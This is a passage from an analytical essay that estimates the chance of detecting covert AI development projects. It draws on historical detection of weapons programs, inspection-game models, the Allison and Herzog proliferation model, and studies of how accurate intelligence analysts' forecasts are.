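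The usual reply is that people exposed many of the programs. The table of thirteen programs partly supports this. Human sources were central to four of the nine confirmations: spies in the Manhattan Project, defectors from Biopreparat and from Iraq, and the exile group that revealed Natanz. To estimate the rate for human sources alone, an analyst can treat every program found in another way as censored, since nobody knows when someone would have talked. Four detections in 69 years give a rate of 0.058 a year, or a 16% chance within three years, compared with 32% for all sources.

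A stricter count, which includes only cases where information from people was enough by itself, gives a lower estimate. It excludes Iraq and Natanz, where inspectors still had to examine the equipment on site, and leaves only the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat. That gives a detection rate of 0.029 a year, or an 8% chance of detection within three years.

In the worked estimate, using only the four human-source cases for the staff rate lowers the middle figure from 11% to 9%, and using only two cases lowers it to 7%. The objection is correct, but the choice of cases affects the estimate less than the scaling exponent, which moved the middle figure between 7% and 35%.

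However, all four programs in that reply belong to the larger group in the historical data, and no informant exposed any of the small teams. An informant from a weapons program can also point to a building whose purpose inspectors can recognise, but the purpose of a room of servers is harder to identify. Secret software projects would be a closer reference class. That class would include PRISM, which was exposed after six years, but Snowden revealed it to newspapers rather than to a foreign service.

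### How AI changes the search

AI may make past detection rates obsolete by helping both people who keep secrets and people who try to uncover them. Mulligan expects AI to make surveillance much cheaper. Following a trained case officer used to take several teams of people, so only the most capable security services could do it regularly. Software can now search camera footage for faces and unusual movements, and small drones could follow every suspected officer around the clock. In a country with such a system, a case officer will find it harder to meet a source.

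A government's cameras help protect its own covert project, but they make an independent group easier to find if the government is looking for it. An analyst should therefore not apply the same correction for AI to both kinds of project.

AI also helps the case officer. Mulligan suggests using it to advise officers on how to persuade a particular person, to check that sources live and work where they claim, and to handle the first contact with volunteers. Most volunteers are useless or dangerous, but many of the most valuable agents started as volunteers. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose one volunteer in twenty is telling the truth. At 98% accuracy for both kinds, 72% of the people the system accepts would be truthful. At 80% accuracy, only 17% would be. (Some volunteers are sincere and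 deluded, and no lie detector will catch them.)

Intercepted messages may become less reliable. Mulligan imagines a country that fakes ten phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. A human source might know which call is real, so he argues convincingly that human intelligence will become more important. But a source can become more valuable simply because other methods have got worse, and in that case the overall detection rate would fall. His article is mainly about what intelligence officers ought to do, and it doesn't estimate either effect.

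*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models how likely a covert nuclear program is to be found. It gives technology that helps a state build a bomb unnoticed a starting score of 20, and detection technology a starting score of 50. AI drives the first score up an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The chance of finding a program depends on the gap between the scores, but never falls below 10%. In the model, states attempt a covert program at a rate of 0.05 a year.

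The next table gives their results for ten years. An ambitious detection program has three large upgrades within six years, while the ordinary case has two small ones. The paper gives the first crossing date, and the other two are calculated from its formula.

| Initial doubling time of the hiding score | Year it overtakes detection | Expected undetected attempts | With an ambitious detection program |
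|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

These results follow almost entirely from the assumptions. Allison and Herzog chose such a steep curve that the chance of detection is nearly 100% until the scores cross and falls to about 10% soon afterwards. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years left after the crossing. In the first row, 3.7 years are left, which gives 0.17. The finding that better detection can't keep up with very fast AI progress also follows from the inputs, because the ambitious program raises the detection score to only 82, while the ceiling for hiding is 120. When Allison and Herzog let the number of attempts rise up to fourfold once hiding becomes easy, the estimate of 0.40 rises to 1.44, mostly because of that multiplier.

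Some of the inputs also have weak support. Allison and Herzog base the steepness on the IAEA's 90% detection target, which inspectors set for declared material, not for secret sites. They base the rate of 0.05 partly on the two to four clandestine programs discovered since 1991, but that count leaves out attempts that nobody discovered. If services find only half of all programs, the rate of attempts is twice as high. They also state that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI progress is fastest. In their formula, that change lowers the share of programs that escape detection from 90% to 85%, which reduces the risk by about 6%.

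Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction, and tested other values for most inputs. Their best evidence is that governments gave inspectors wider access only after the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991, and improved the tracking of trade and shipping after the exposure of A.Q. Khan's network. Commercial AI keeps advancing between such crises, so detection could fall behind for several years at a time.

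An analyst can let the detection rate change over time. With a starting rate of 0.038 a year, the figure used in the middle estimate, the chance of detection within three years is 6% if the rate halves every year and 23% if it doubles every year.

### Projects that respond to the search

People who expect a service to catch them may never start a project, and those who do start will adapt to the search. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which an inspector and a potential rule-breaker each take the other's choice into account when deciding what to do. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the model's purpose as finding an inspection scheme that ideally makes people obey the rule.

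Suppose a service chooses whether to search for a covert project, and a group chooses whether to start one. A search finds an existing project 60% of the time. The service loses 1 if it searches and 20 if a project goes undetected. The group gains 4 if its project goes undetected and loses 6 if the service catches it.

| | Group doesn't start | Group starts |
|---|---|---|
| Service searches | Service −1, group 0 | Service −9, group −2 |
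| Service doesn't search | Service 0, group 0 | Service −20, group +4 |

The −9 is the cost of the search plus a 40% chance of losing 20. The −2 is a 40% chance of gaining 4 and a 60% chance of losing 6.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the service always searches, the group stays out. Searching is then a waste, so the service stops, and the group starts. In the stable solution, called a Nash equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. The service searches two thirds of the time, so a group that starts has a 40% chance of detection (two thirds of 60%). This equals G/(G + F), the deterrence threshold from earlier, with a prize G of 4 and a penalty F of 6. The group starts one time in twelve.

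If the penalty rises from 6 to 16, the threshold falls to 20%. The service then searches a third of the time, and the group still starts one time in twelve. The chance of detection halves, even though the service is no worse at searching. A low historical detection rate might therefore reflect severe penalties rather than poor spying.

The service does better if it can credibly announce that it will search slightly more than two thirds of the time, because the group then stays out. The service loses about 0.67 on average, compared with 1.67 in the equilibrium. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds a similar effect over a series of inspections. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys for as long as inspections remain. A treaty's inspectorate can publish such a schedule, but an intelligence service can't easily do so without revealing its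 methods, so deterrence depends on what people guess about the service.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a group that may suffer even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives the condition for deterrence when false alarms are possible. In the example, if a group that does nothing wrong has a 10% chance of a false alarm, with a loss of 2, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 40% to 42%. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds the requirement that inspectors find a violation within a critical time, which corresponds to the completion date of an AI project.

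Real people also adapt in ways that a simple game leaves out. Avenhaus applies the same method to ticket inspectors in Munich, where the theory predicts that fines will just cover the cost of inspections. Munich inspected about as many passengers as the theory recommends, but the fines covered only about half the cost. One reason Avenhaus suggests is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and avoid them.

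Deterrence also changes which projects exist. Suppose 100 groups could start a project, and a chance of detection above 40% would deter any of them. Fifty are easy to find and would face a 60% chance of detection, while the other fifty are hard to find and would face a 10% chance. The average chance across all 100 is 35%. If every group knows its own chance, only the fifty that are hard to find will start, and the service will find 10% of the projects. If ten of the easy-to-find groups misjudge their chances and also start, the service will find about 18%.

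The best reply is that the historical rate already includes this effect, since it comes from programs that governments and sects chose to start despite the risk. That rate can still mislead if AI projects face different incentives. If the prize is nine times as large as the penalty, starting is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 90%, so all 100 groups start and the service finds 35% of the projects. People who think superintelligence would be an enormous prize should expect little deterrence and more careless projects among those that start.

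Precautions against detection also slow a project down. In the middle estimate, a project with a mean time to completion of three years has a 10% chance of timely detection. If precautions halve both the detection rate and the project's speed, that chance stays at 10%. If they halve the detection rate but slow the work by only a tenth, it falls to 6%.

### What outsiders can know about intelligence services

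Intelligence services keep their best methods and many of their successes secret, so an outsider's estimate of how often they detect projects through intercepted communications is largely a guess. The historical rate avoids only part of this problem, because it counts known discoveries by any method but still misses those kept secret.

An outsider can give a range and work out what would change the conclusion. The middle estimate would reach 50% only if interception alone found small projects at a rate of 0.2 a year, twenty times the assumed value. At that rate, a service would take about five years on average to find a given project. Someone with access to secret information could judge whether that rate is realistic and replace the assumed value without changing the rest of the calculation.

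Such a person's judgment would help only if intelligence officers are good at estimating probabilities. The best evidence that they can be comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from a government unit in which 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, and their managers reviewed them. Two experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened.

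The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074. This score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so perfect forecasts would score 0 and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

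The analysts' main error was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing each forecast with a more extreme one, such as 90% for 75%, reduced the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other agencies not to copy this adjustment without studying their own forecasts. The adjustment also turns 10% into zero, which would make it a particularly bad idea for forecasts about covert projects.

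The selection of forecasts doesn't seem to explain the result. Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. About 16% of all unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". Treating these forecasts as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the result applies more widely. Almost all the forecasts (96%) covered less than a year, and over half had nearly perfect scores, which suggests that many questions were easy. The experts rated each question's difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could affect their ratings. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that a Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, although missing one great war matters more than many small errors. The same problem arises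 with covert projects. If one group in 2,000 is running a project, an analyst who says 0% for every group misses it but still gets an almost perfect score of 0.0005.

Analysts also learn whether their routine forecasts were right, for example when a president wins or loses an election. But if a service wrongly concludes that there is no covert project, it may not find out for decades. Mandel and Barnes studied only forecasts of events and left out the quarter of the unit's judgments that explained past or current events. The judgment that a certain institute is hiding an AI project isn't a forecast of a public event either.

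*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, but two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that they were overconfident about the current state of the world as well as the future.

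The two studies are compatible. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew and had to defend their numbers to managers and other experts. A service estimating its chance of finding small AI projects would have less experience and almost no feedback, so overconfidence seems the more likely error.

Intelligence reports without numerical probabilities are also hard to score. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market by having readers assign probabilities to the reports' wording. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a reply, objects that the readers' probabilities closely followed their own opinions, so the numbers may not show what the reports meant. The readers' own forecasts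 were about as accurate as the market's. To learn how good its judgments are, a service has to write down a probability when it makes them.

### Testing an estimate

The most direct test would be to plant some projects and see whether a service finds them. An organiser could set up 20 teams, each with 20 people and 300 chips, without telling the service where they are. With every other parameter at its middle value, the service should find one or two teams over three years if the scaling exponent is 1, and seven if it is 0. If researchers treated four or more discoveries as evidence for 0 and fewer as evidence for 1, they would be wrong about 5% of the time in either case. This test would distinguish between the two exponents much better than the historical data, which fit any value from 0 to 1.

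The test would be expensive, since the chips alone would cost about $210 million at the earlier price of $35,000 each. It would also be unrealistic, because nobody would feel compelled by conscience to report a fake project. The exercise would therefore test interception and trade records better than human sources. A service that knew about the exercise might also look harder than usual.

A blind trial on known clusters would be cheaper. Researchers could give analysts satellite images, electricity data and trade records for 50 sites with small clusters and 50 similar sites without them, and ask which sites have clusters. If the analysts identified 10 of the 50 clusters, the detection chance under those conditions would be about 20%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 34%. But the analysts would choose among 100 sites instead of searching a whole country, and the owners would have made no effort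 to hide their clusters. Fifty empty sites are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even if the analysts made no mistakes on them, the true rate could be as high as 6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 empty sites with no false alarms.

Experts' guesses are also easier to trust if researchers ask the same experts for probabilities on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who do well. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) shows that such scoring is practical on a large scale. In a tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, some people were consistently better than others over two years. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information were both associated with better forecasts.

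For AI projects, the questions used to test experts could come from newly opened archives on weapons programs, which most experts haven't read, or concern events that will soon be settled, such as how many chips the next smuggling indictment will cover. Skill on these questions might not carry over to secret research teams, but if experts are badly overconfident about smuggling, their estimates on harder questions probably shouldn't get much weight.

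The published estimates for AI discussed so far didn't come from tests like these. The closest to such a test is Epoch AI's comparison of a public list of AI supercomputers with chip sales, but the list mostly covered large clusters that nobody was hiding. Governments may have run their own exercises without publishing the results.
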